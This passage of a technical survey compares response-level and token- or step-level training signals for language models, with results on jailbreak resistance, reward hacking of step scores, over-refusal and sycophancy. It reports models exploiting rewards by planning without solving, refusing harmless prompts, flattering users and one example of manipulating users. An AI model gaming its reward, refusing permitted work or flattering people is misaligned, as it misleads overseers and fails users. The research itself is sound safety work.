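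RAPO's advantage looks larger in the main results, but these combine the effects of the reasoning score and the initial fine-tuning. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 7.4% with RAPO and 38.5% with GRPO using only the final-response reward. On the smaller model, the rate was 31.4% with GRPO alone and 22.3% with the RAPO pipeline when only the final response was rewarded, a difference probably due to the fine-tuning.

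Fixed attack sets can overstate how well a model resists attackers who adapt to it. The smaller Qwen3 model trained with RAPO complied with none of the plain harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. When another language model kept rewriting those requests in response to failures, 17% to 19% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of two rewriting methods it used. Another training method, which teaches models to infer the user's intent, did slightly better against one of the two, with 14% of attacks succeeding.

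SAVeR² uses four scores, which measure whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer offers useful advice along with any refusal. GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines written for each prompt. On a sample of responses, it agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time on every score.

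Sun and colleagues compared SAVeR² with methods that used a single signal for whether the response was safe. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rewritten requests come from StrongReject. The last column shows how often the model's reasoning dealt soundly with the risk on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that judges the reasoning and the answer separately.

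| Training | Attack success, rewritten requests | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Sound safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.9% | 5.2% | 29.4% |
| PPO | 2.9% | 1.6% | 46.0% |
| GRPO | 5.4% | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| SAVeR² | 0% | 1.6% | 77.9% |

The clearest difference is in the reasoning. Of the 250 WildJailbreak prompts in this test, SAVeR² failed on four and GRPO on two. The pattern was similar for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose share of safe answers rose only from 94.6% to 98.8% while sound safety reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The benefit may depend on model size, since SAVeR² scored 30.6% for reasoning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about the same as DPO's 30.1%.

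These comparisons test more than the four scores, because SAVeR² also has an initial fine-tuning stage, selects prompts of moderate difficulty and adjusts the safety gradient when it conflicts with training on mathematics and coding. To test the scores separately, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table averages StrongReject results over plain requests and two kinds of disguised requests.

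| Score removed | Attack success, StrongReject | Attack success, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Safety reasoning | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Harmful content | 21.8% | 33.6% |
| Consistency | 7.2% | 6.8% |

Each of these scores contributed to safety, and the score for harmful content mattered most. That score is also the closest to an ordinary judgement of the whole response. But on WildJailbreak, every version with a score missing did worse than GRPO with its single safety signal. Splitting the judgement into parts therefore doesn't seem necessary for safe answers, although it helped this model reason about risk.

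Neither RAPO nor SAVeR² applies its reasoning score only to the reasoning tokens. The most direct test of crediting reasoning separately is still AW-DPO's comparison with DPO on the same data, where most of the improvement was on encoded prompts.

### Training on whole responses that contain reasoning

ERPO shows how far ordinary DPO can go once the model reasons about safety. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning that judged each request against written safety rules. They fine-tuned models to produce this reasoning before answering. For the DPO stage, they ranked three kinds of response to a harmful request, from best to worst:

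1. correct reasoning followed by a safe answer;
2. reasoning that starts badly, corrects itself and leads to a safe answer;
3. incorrect reasoning followed by an unsafe answer.

The DPO loss covers the reasoning and answer together, with no weights for the parts. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Training | Plain request | Prefilled opening | Optimised prompt | Optimised string |
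|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning and DPO without reasoning | 47.5% | 76.3% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| | Fine-tuning with reasoning | 11.3% | 18.8% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| | The same, then DPO (ERPO) | 0% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original model | 25.0% | 57.5% | 0% | 30.0% |
| | DPO without reasoning | 26.3% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 49.4% |
| | Fine-tuning with reasoning | 7.5% | 8.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
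| | The same, then DPO (ERPO) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement again came from fine-tuning with reasoning. DPO then removed most of the remaining failures on the base model, but made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned one. Part of ERPO's lead on that model comes from a weak baseline, since DPO without reasoning made the original model much more vulnerable to optimised prompts. The training data probably also helped against prefilled openings, because Feng and colleagues sometimes placed the opening of an unsafe response before the correct reasoning, much like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.

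DPO contributed more on specialised scientific requests, where the danger may be hidden in chemical notation. On the safety questions in SciKnowEval, it cut the instruction-tuned model's rate of harmful responses from 10.3% to 1.9%. On SciSafeEval, the rate fell from 72.4% to 54.2%, which is still very high. The training data included 4,000 preference examples about molecules and proteins, so the gain may not extend to other fields.

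Kim and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps even when the reward doesn't score its content. Their method, TARS, lightly fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then trains it with GRPO. The reward depends only on the answer, apart from a check that the reasoning has the right format. A moderation system scores the answer's safety for harmful prompts, and a reward model scores its helpfulness for harmless ones.

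The key control was reinforcement learning with the same prompts and answer reward but no reasoning. Kim and colleagues also trained models with reasoning using supervised fine-tuning and a version of DPO that ranked responses by the same reward. They ran each method on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful, and measured safety under four attacks and the rate of needless refusals. TARS had the best trade-off between the two. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came second, ahead of supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, so the training method mattered as well as the reasoning.

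Among responses with a completed reasoning trace, TARS stayed safe 94.5% of the time against automatically rewritten requests, compared with 73.0% for supervised fine-tuning. Against optimised strings, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%. When the reasoning was complete, the judge read only the answer, so these figures don't account for any harmful detail in the reasoning.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment also teaches a model to reason about written safety rules and hides the reasoning from the reward model during reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of this training, which makes TARS the more informative experiment. TARS shows that rewarding only the answer can make reasoning useful for safety.

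### Needless refusals

Some of these safety gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. The table shows refusals of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts alongside attack success on WildJailbreak. The two studies judged responses differently, so the figures are comparable only within each model.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompts refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
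| Qwen3-8B | Original model | 0.8% | 62.3% |
| | GRPO, final response only | 4.8% | 38.5% |
| | RAPO | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original model | 3% | 46.8% |
| | SAVeR² | 42% | 1.6% |
| | SAVeR² with harmless prompts added | 10% | 4.4% |

RAPO refused twice as many harmless prompts as GRPO, though its reduction in attack success was also large. Refusals of harmless prompts rose much more with SAVeR². The version behind its main safety results refused 42% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and an average of 48% across three such tests. Sun and colleagues then added harmless prompts to the training data and rewarded the model for recognising them as harmless and answering. The average fell to 22%, still well above the original model's 5%, while attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 4.4%.

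ERPO appears to have made needless refusals less common. Feng and colleagues report that the share of appropriate responses on XSTest rose from 88.5% to 97.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 92.5% after fine-tuning alone. However, it is unclear which prompts these percentages cover, because they are consistent with a test of 200 prompts, while XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

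The mixture of training prompts strongly affects this trade-off. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts restored longer reasoning. Including some harmless prompts that sounded dangerous reduced needless refusals further without making the model less safe.

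## Which approach holds up under heavy optimisation and on new tasks?

Over many updates, a model may learn to exploit a weak training signal by raising its score in ways unrelated to the quality its developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Scoring the parts of a response separately gives the model more information about its mistakes, but also more scores to exploit. This is easiest to study in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

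### Correct answers and correct reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of process supervision (of each step) and outcome supervision (of the final result) on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K and measured both the share of final answers that were wrong and the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained a mistake. In one example of the second kind of error, the model correctly answered that someone needs 12 face masks, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

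The process-based model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people, while the outcome-based model trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Each model produced 96 solutions per question, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
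| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers, and it needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds. But more of those answers relied on bad reasoning. The reasoning figures are noisy, since the 3.5% error rate could be from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on whether one annotator or both had to find a mistake.

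The two reward models performed about equally well, even though only one was trained on human step labels. The outcome reward model's training data labelled every step by whether the final answer was right, so many labels were wrong for the step itself. Its predictions still agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction.

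*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions only to set them out step by step, and did not use reinforcement learning to improve it. They then tested whether a reward model could pick a correct solution from many samples. The process reward model scored each solution by the estimated probability that every step was right, and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from the MATH dataset.

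Choosing the best of many samples is a mild form of optimisation against the reward model, since a larger pool contains more solutions that the model could score too highly. The process model's lead over the outcome model grew with the size of the pool, so its scores were more robust to this optimisation. However, selection is limited to solutions that the generator already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the generator towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

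The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on identical data, using the large process model to supply the labels. Process supervision did best at every data size. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than checks of the final answer, because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Part of the benefit of process supervision therefore comes from removing these false positives, and the rest from locating the mistake.

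Evidence on unfamiliar problems is mixed. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large process model chose correct solutions 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the large outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. Its lead over the outcome model ranged from 4 points on competition mathematics to 18 on calculus. But, as before, the two models were trained on different data. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on algebra problems from a dataset not used in training. All of the models got 60% to 70% wrong, and their error rates did not clearly depend on the type of supervision.

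### Comparing the next step from the same starting point

Step-DPO brings process supervision to preference pairs. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes the procedure, which concentrates on the first mistake:

1. The model writes a solution, and a stronger model finds the first wrong step.
2. The correct steps before it become a fixed prefix.
3. A correct next step, continuing from that prefix, becomes the chosen text. The wrong step is the rejected text.
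4. DPO trains the model on those two steps alone.

If the first mistake is at step $k$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})} \right)$$

Here $s_{<k}$ is the correct prefix, and $s_k^w$ and $s_k^l$ are the right and wrong next steps. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses the same form to compare the best and worst candidates for each step.

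For example, suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils and gives away 20, and the model must work out how many are left. It correctly writes $12 \times 15 = 180$, then wrongly adds 20 to get 200. Step-DPO keeps the multiplication and trains the model to prefer "$180 - 20 = 160$" to "$180 + 20 = 200$" as the next step. Ordinary DPO on two separately written solutions would also penalise the rejected solution's multiplication and anything after the mistake.

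Step-DPO is mathematically the same as ordinary DPO with the correct steps moved into the prompt. If two full solutions start with identical text, the terms for that text also cancel in ordinary DPO's margin, so the loss doesn't train on it. Step-DPO's precision comes from which texts are compared, much as DPO learned more when GPT-4 rewrote only the faulty parts of rejected responses. Step-DPO also trains on preferences about the step itself, which token weights estimated from whole responses don't provide.

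Step-DPO depends on finding the first wrong step. *Full-Step-DPO* instead uses a process reward model to score every step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes several other sources of step-level pairs. Some researchers search over many continuations and compare the estimated value of each step, while CausalFlow changes a step and checks whether the failure disappears. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared its own method with a version of Step-DPO that used labels from Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, so any mistakes in those labels would end up in the preference data.

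*GPO* (2025) reports that applying DPO to critical steps improved on plain DPO in all seven of its reported scores, by between one and seven points. It also proves a theorem about an idealised version, in which the preferred step is determined by each candidate's advantage $A$ under the reference model. The best policy then scales each step's probability in proportion to a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$, so the method could be sensitive to bad estimates of $A$. Overestimating an advantage by 0.5 makes the weight 2.7 times too large at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 148 times too large at $\beta = 0.1$.

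### Why models exploit step rewards

Step-DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new steps and can learn to produce the kinds that the reward model overrates. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to judge, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. A learned reward model is also prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues.

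*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the problem comes from adding step scores together. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. When researchers use a process reward model to choose between finished solutions, they often take the lowest step score instead, since one bad step can ruin a solution. The invented scores below show the difference.

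| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in two steps | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Restates the problem in six steps and stops | 0.7 six times | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Restates the problem in six steps, then makes a mistake | 0.7 six times, then −0.6 | 3.6 | −0.6 |

Summing the scores ranks the response that never attempts an answer first and the correct solution last. Taking the minimum puts the correct solution first, but the response with no answer still scores well because it contains no errors. The minimum therefore reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't reward reaching an answer.

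The method of Cheng and colleagues, PURE, assigns credit from the worst step, $w$. In a response of $n$ steps with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the return of step $t$ is:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, they use a smoother version that multiplies each reward by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

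Low rewards get large weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step's reward remains, which gives the exact minimum.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a nine-step solution from real training. The first three steps only planned the work, and the reward model scored them highly. With summing, they received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first wrong step received −1.07, so training would make planning more likely and solving less likely. With the smoother minimum, all nine credits were negative and the first wrong step had the largest penalty.

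Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models. When they summed the model's scores for each reasoning step, training collapsed almost at once. When they used the lowest score instead, the results matched those of training on checkable final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was also trained with checked answers for a tenth of its problems, averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

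This is good evidence that the way developers combine step scores matters as much as the scores themselves. It is less clear evidence for component-level credit, because under the exact minimum every step up to the worst one receives the same return, so the signal looks much more like a single score for the response. The minimum can also be exploited, since a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Besides planning without solving, the exploits that Cheng and colleagues found included one-step responses and responses with no steps. They had to change the baseline they subtract from each reward to prevent the one-step exploit.

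Work from 2026 is still cautious about learned step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on these scores can exploit systematic quirks in the reward model without reasoning any better, so it uses a verifier to control when step-level supervision applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each step's output against a declared type, such as a list of numbers. A model can't pass this check by writing persuasively, but the check would miss the mistake in the pencil example, because 160 and 200 are both numbers.

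*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses no step labels. It trains a model to judge solutions and rewards it only for correctly predicting whether the final result is right. The model also becomes better at judging individual steps, much like the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues. This method should work when the correctness of the steps determines the result and the model can't predict the result without checking them. Outcome rewards have also had more practical success so far. Wang and colleagues recount how the DeepSeek-R1 work used them to produce sophisticated reasoning in a base model without any supervised reasoning data.

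### DPO can exploit its own reward

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward can still rise while performance falls. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found this in models that translate questions into SQL database queries. They built preference pairs by running queries on the database to see which were correct. When responses consisted only of a query, DPO made six of ten models less accurate than they had been after supervised fine-tuning. When the models were instead fine-tuned on data with step-by-step reasoning added by GPT-4o-mini, their responses included reasoning and DPO improved all ten.

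The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bird, a benchmark of large databases.

| | Query only, before DPO | Query only, after DPO | With reasoning, before DPO | With reasoning, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 58.8% | 59.0% | 57.4% | 61.9% |
| Queries that fail to run | 2.0% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| Average query length (characters) | 173 | 219 | 178 | 182 |

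In models that didn't reason, accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the implicit reward of their own outputs kept rising. In one broken query, the model gave an exceptionally high reward to a token that never appeared in its training data. With reasoning, the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did. Extra preference data kept improving the models that reasoned, but not the others.

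Both versions used ordinary response-level DPO, so this kind of training can withstand more optimisation when the response contains reasoning. Reasoning written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model also helped, so the benefit did not depend on a strong model writing it. The benefit also appeared on versions of another benchmark, Spider, with wording and databases altered to test robustness. The GAW-PO experiments used a different remedy, a weaker penalty on rejected tokens, which kept DPO from collapsing at low $\beta$.

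### Should the unit of training match the unit of reward?

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, is based on the principle that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. GRPO gives each response one score but makes a separate correction for every token. The corrections are needed because an earlier version of the model wrote the responses. Each correction is the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier one.

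The Qwen team objects that a ratio for a single sampled token is too noisy to correct anything, and that this noise builds up over long responses. GSPO therefore uses one ratio for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\rho(y) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a response has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.7. GRPO scales each token's gradient by its own ratio, apart from clipping, which limits the effect of extreme ratios. GSPO scales all four gradients by the fourth root of the ratios' product, about 1.002. The Qwen team reports that this makes training more stable.

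The specific problem doesn't arise in DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset and uses no such corrections. DPO also satisfies the principle, since each preference produces a single factor shared by every token in the pair. The principle counts against inferring token weights from whole-response preferences, because those weights add distinctions that the data may not support. This objection doesn't apply to Step-DPO, where both the preference and the loss concern a single step.

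But matching the units does not guarantee success. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training collapsed when step rewards were summed, even though each step received credit from step-level scores. Conversely, TIS-DPO outperformed DPO even though it infers token weights from whole-response preferences. Jia and colleagues also proved that learning from total rewards need not require vastly more data, although their conditions fit text poorly. The principle is best understood as a warning that finer signals need more information to keep them from being noisy.

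### Facts and structured records

Outside mathematics, a sentence is often easier to judge than a whole answer. Mask-DPO (2025) checks each sentence for factual accuracy, then trains only on the true sentences of the chosen response and the false sentences of the rejected one. Ordinary DPO would also reinforce any false statements in the chosen response.

Mask-DPO appears to transfer to new topics. Training raised the factuality score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49% to 78% on questions about topics missing from its training data. On a separate test of biographies, the score rose from 30% to 39%. Adding more topics to the training data helped more than adding more questions about the same topics. Both score gains are measured against the original model, so they include whatever ordinary DPO would have achieved with the same data. The smaller gain on biographies suggests that much of the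 improvement is specific to the kind of question.

When a model fills in a structured record, a few tokens can decide whether the entire output is correct. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two such tasks: labelling messages between patients and clinicians, and extracting concepts and their relations from scientific text. The output is in JSON, a data format full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names, and a correct record may differ from an incorrect one in a single label.

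Fodeh and colleagues built their preference pairs around such near misses. About 60% came from mistakes that the fine-tuned model made on held-out data, and the rest from cases that experts had found ambiguous. Their loss is ordinary DPO plus a term that raises the probability of uncertain tokens in the correct output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_t g_t \big[ -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \big]}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}$$

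The gate $g_t$ is 1 if the model gives the token a probability below a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.87, and 0 otherwise. Token-level imitation therefore skips a closing bracket with a probability of 0.99 but adds training on a correct label with a probability of 0.6. The preference still applies to the whole output, so TAB-PO combines a response-level comparison with this token-level imitation.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many items a model finds with how many of its findings are correct, for Llama-3.1-8B.

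| Training | Detailed message labels | Scientific relations | Mentions of the same entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.5 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 51.1 | 40.6 |
| TDPO | 73.8 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| TI-DPO | 75.8 | 49.5 | 41.6 |
| TAB-PO | 80.6 | 56.6 | 46.2 |

TAB-PO beat the best of six alternatives in 39 of 42 comparisons across six models. TDPO and TI-DPO also work at the token level but did no better than DPO overall, so a finer signal alone was not enough to improve on DPO. IPO, a response-level method, reduced one model's score for detailed labels on the patient messages from 74.5 to 6.3.

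It is less certain that TAB-PO succeeds by choosing the right tokens. Fodeh and colleagues varied the threshold on a 3-billion-parameter model. Raising the threshold to 0.95, so that the extra term covered more tokens, barely changed the score for detailed message labels (77.9 compared with 78.1). Lowering it to 0.25 reduced the score to 48.6. Quadrupling the weight of the extra term, from $\lambda = 0.5$ to 2, raised the score to 80.8. The model evidently benefits from more training on correct outputs, and covering enough tokens seems to matter more than excluding easy ones. Applying the term to every token would test this directly.

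### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or please them rather than be accurate. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Chinese-language models that simulate a therapist talking to an autistic child. If the child says that excavators have wings, or changes the subject, the model should return to the question without agreeing or offering praise.

Lai and colleagues took real dialogues and had GPT-4.1 write mistaken or evasive replies from the child. A model trained as a therapist then responded. GPT-4.1 corrected the response if it was sycophantic and made it sycophantic if it was not, changing as little as possible in both cases. After an expert removed unsuitable examples, 912 training pairs and 182 test cases remained. TD-DPO compares the two responses in each pair and gives a weight of 2 to rejected tokens that differ and 0.5 to shared ones. The chosen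 tokens keep a weight of 1.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and a human expert gave similar ratings. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat.

| Training | Responses without sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.2% | 9.5 | 0.98% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 0.36% |
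| DPO on differing tokens only | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.33% |

TD-DPO leads DPO by 10 of the 182 cases on this model, and by 17 and 18 cases on two others. DPO also made the responses longer and more repetitive, apparently because it made the model less likely to stop. In one example, the DPO-trained model corrected the child but then asked the same question repeatedly. SimPO, which also trains at the response level, avoided this effect.

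Training only on the differing tokens removed most of the repetition but did little better than DPO at preventing sycophancy. This suggests that precise targeting doesn't explain the result, because if it did, this method should have worked best. Lai and colleagues conclude that the shared tokens act as anchors that keep the rest of the response stable.

The loss suggests a more specific explanation. Under ordinary DPO, any opening words that the two responses share get no net push, because a weight of +1 in the chosen response cancels −1 in the rejected one. TD-DPO lowers the second weight to 0.5, so the shared opening gets a net push of +0.5. It therefore imitates the shared text a little, much as TAB-PO imitates correct tokens. (The cancellation is exact only up to the first difference, since later tokens follow different text.)

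Lai and colleagues also tried applying the weights of 2 and 0.5 to both responses, or only to the chosen one, and the results fit this explanation.

| Responses with weights of 2 and 0.5 | Net push on a shared opening | Without sycophancy | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected only (TD-DPO) | +0.5 | 92.3% | 0.33% |
| Both | 0 | 90.1% | 1.41% |
| Chosen only | −0.5 | 80.8% | 5.28% |

Versions that penalised shared text more heavily performed worse. Imitation is therefore a plausible cause of TD-DPO's stability, although the weights on differing tokens also changed. Results also depended on how closely Lai and colleagues matched the responses in each pair. When GPT-4.1 could rewrite responses freely, TD-DPO's score fell from 92.3% to 87.9% and DPO's from 86.8% to 84.1%. DPO on closely matched pairs therefore scored about a point below TD-DPO on loosely matched ones.

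Lai and colleagues also tested the method on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer. TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for DPO, a gap of about seven questions. They trained new models on this dataset first, so the test shows that the method works on a second kind of data, but not that a model trained on therapy dialogues becomes less sycophantic on other tasks.

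### Noisy labels

Incorrect labels affect the two kinds of training differently. In response-level training, the usual error is a swapped preference. DPO can tolerate some of these errors when similar pairs recur. If 20% of the labels on equivalent pairs are wrong, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, which still favours the better response. But a model that trains for long enough may memorise the swapped pairs individually.

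Labelling each step creates more chances for error. If a labeller has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each step, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong label. In Step-DPO, mistakenly marking an early step as wrong would make a correct step the rejected one. Human labels also need checking. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs because annotators disagreed too much or the problems were ambiguous.

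In a direct comparison of the two approaches, swapped preferences did less harm to TIS-DPO than to DPO. This is evidence that token weights can make training more robust to wrong preferences, even when the weights come from models trained on preference data. The evidence comes from one safety dataset in which preferences between whole responses were swapped, so it doesn't show how wrong labels on individual tokens or steps would affect training.

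Automatic checks also make mistakes. In the SQL experiments, some correct queries ran out of time and were counted as wrong, while wrong queries could return the right result on simple databases in the Spider benchmark. Liu and colleagues note that such errors could affect DPO but did not measure how much. In reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues found that training could collapse within five updates because the answer checker had wrongly accepted long, repetitive solutions.

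## Do the weights show what the model has learned?

Hu and colleagues say that AW-DPO makes a model's alignment more interpretable, but they don't define "interpretable" or test the claim. The claim could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| What we might know | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Where the training signal went | The weights, with the scores and instructions that produced them |
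| Which output tokens changed | Token probabilities before and after training, on new prompts, compared with those of a model trained with equal weights |
| What computation now produces the behaviour | Experiments that alter the trained model's internal activity or its written reasoning, with controls |

The weights show only which parts of the response received the training signal. Suppose training puts most of the weight on reasoning, and the model then refuses to explain how to make a poison after writing that the poison could kill someone. The written reasoning may have led to the refusal, or the word "poison" may have triggered it directly, without the reasoning having any effect. Two models that differ in this way could have had the same training and the same loss.

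Researchers can find out which tokens changed by comparing a trained model with its reference model position by position, as Qi and colleagues did for safety training. Hu and colleagues report no such comparison for AW-DPO. Researchers could also train a second model on the same pairs with the two weights swapped. If the weights explain what a model learns, the two models should differ as the weights predict.

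### Rewording the judge's instructions

AW-DPO derives its weights from GPT-4o's harm scores, so the weights are informative only if those scores are stable. Hu and colleagues reworded GPT-4o's instructions without changing their meaning, then measured the correlation between the new scores and the old ones.

| Text judged | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.91 |
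| Whole response | 0.67 |
| Reasoning only | 0.58 |

Hu and colleagues regard all three figures as evidence of consistent judging, which is fair for answers but generous for reasoning. The scoring guide may be part of the problem. Its scale from refusal to full cooperation suits answers better than reasoning, since a reasoning trace can discuss a dangerous request at length without refusing or cooperating.

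An unstable reasoning score affects both weights, because each weight is a share of the total difference in harm. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.1 for both its reasoning and its answer, and the rejected one scores 0.4 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer. The reasoning then gets a weight of 0.33. For the same text, the reworded instructions could lower the rejected reasoning's score to 0.2, which reduces the weight to 0.14, or raise it to 0.7, which increases the weight to 0.5.

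The correlations don't show how often this happens. If most reasoning scores are close to zero, small changes could produce a low correlation without altering many weights. Comparing the weights calculated from each set of scores would show this directly. Rewording is also a mild test, because the judge and its criteria stay the same. Scores from another judge model or a group of people might differ more from GPT-4o's.

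### Se-DPO and weights that change during training

Token weights raise a different problem, because the tokens that seem important early in training may not seem important later. *Se-DPO*, from August 2026, therefore recalculates the weights at every step. It calls them token credits and computes them from two quantities:

- the size of the token's implicit reward, $|\hat r_t|$, which shows how far training has moved the token's probability;
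- the reference model's entropy at that position, $H_t$, which is high when many next tokens were plausible.

The second quantity is included because implicit rewards are noisier where the reference model was uncertain. The researchers prove that, for a fixed total signal and independent noise, the margin is least noisy when each token's credit is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. A token with a reward of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5 should therefore get twice the credit of one with a reward of 0.4 and a variance of 2.

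Nobody can observe the true rewards or the noise directly, so Se-DPO trains a tiny network $f_\phi$, with only 65 parameters, to turn the two quantities into a credit:

$$c_t = \frac{f_\phi(|\hat r_t|, H_t)}{\text{mean}_{t'}\, f_\phi(|\hat r_{t'}|, H_{t'})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \sum_t c_{w,t}\, \hat r_{w,t} - \sum_t c_{l,t}\, \hat r_{l,t} \Big)$$

Dividing by the mean keeps the average credit in each response at 1. Roughly the first 4% of training is ordinary DPO because all the implicit rewards start near zero. After that, the language model and the small network learn together from the same loss. The method needs no other models and added about 7% to training time in one test.

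The table compares DPO with Se-DPO. The names in brackets are the reward models that labelled the preferences. For the two smaller models, Se-DPO trained only an adapter.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (PairRM) | 41.7% → 47.2% | 30.4% → 42.6% | 8.0 → 7.4 |
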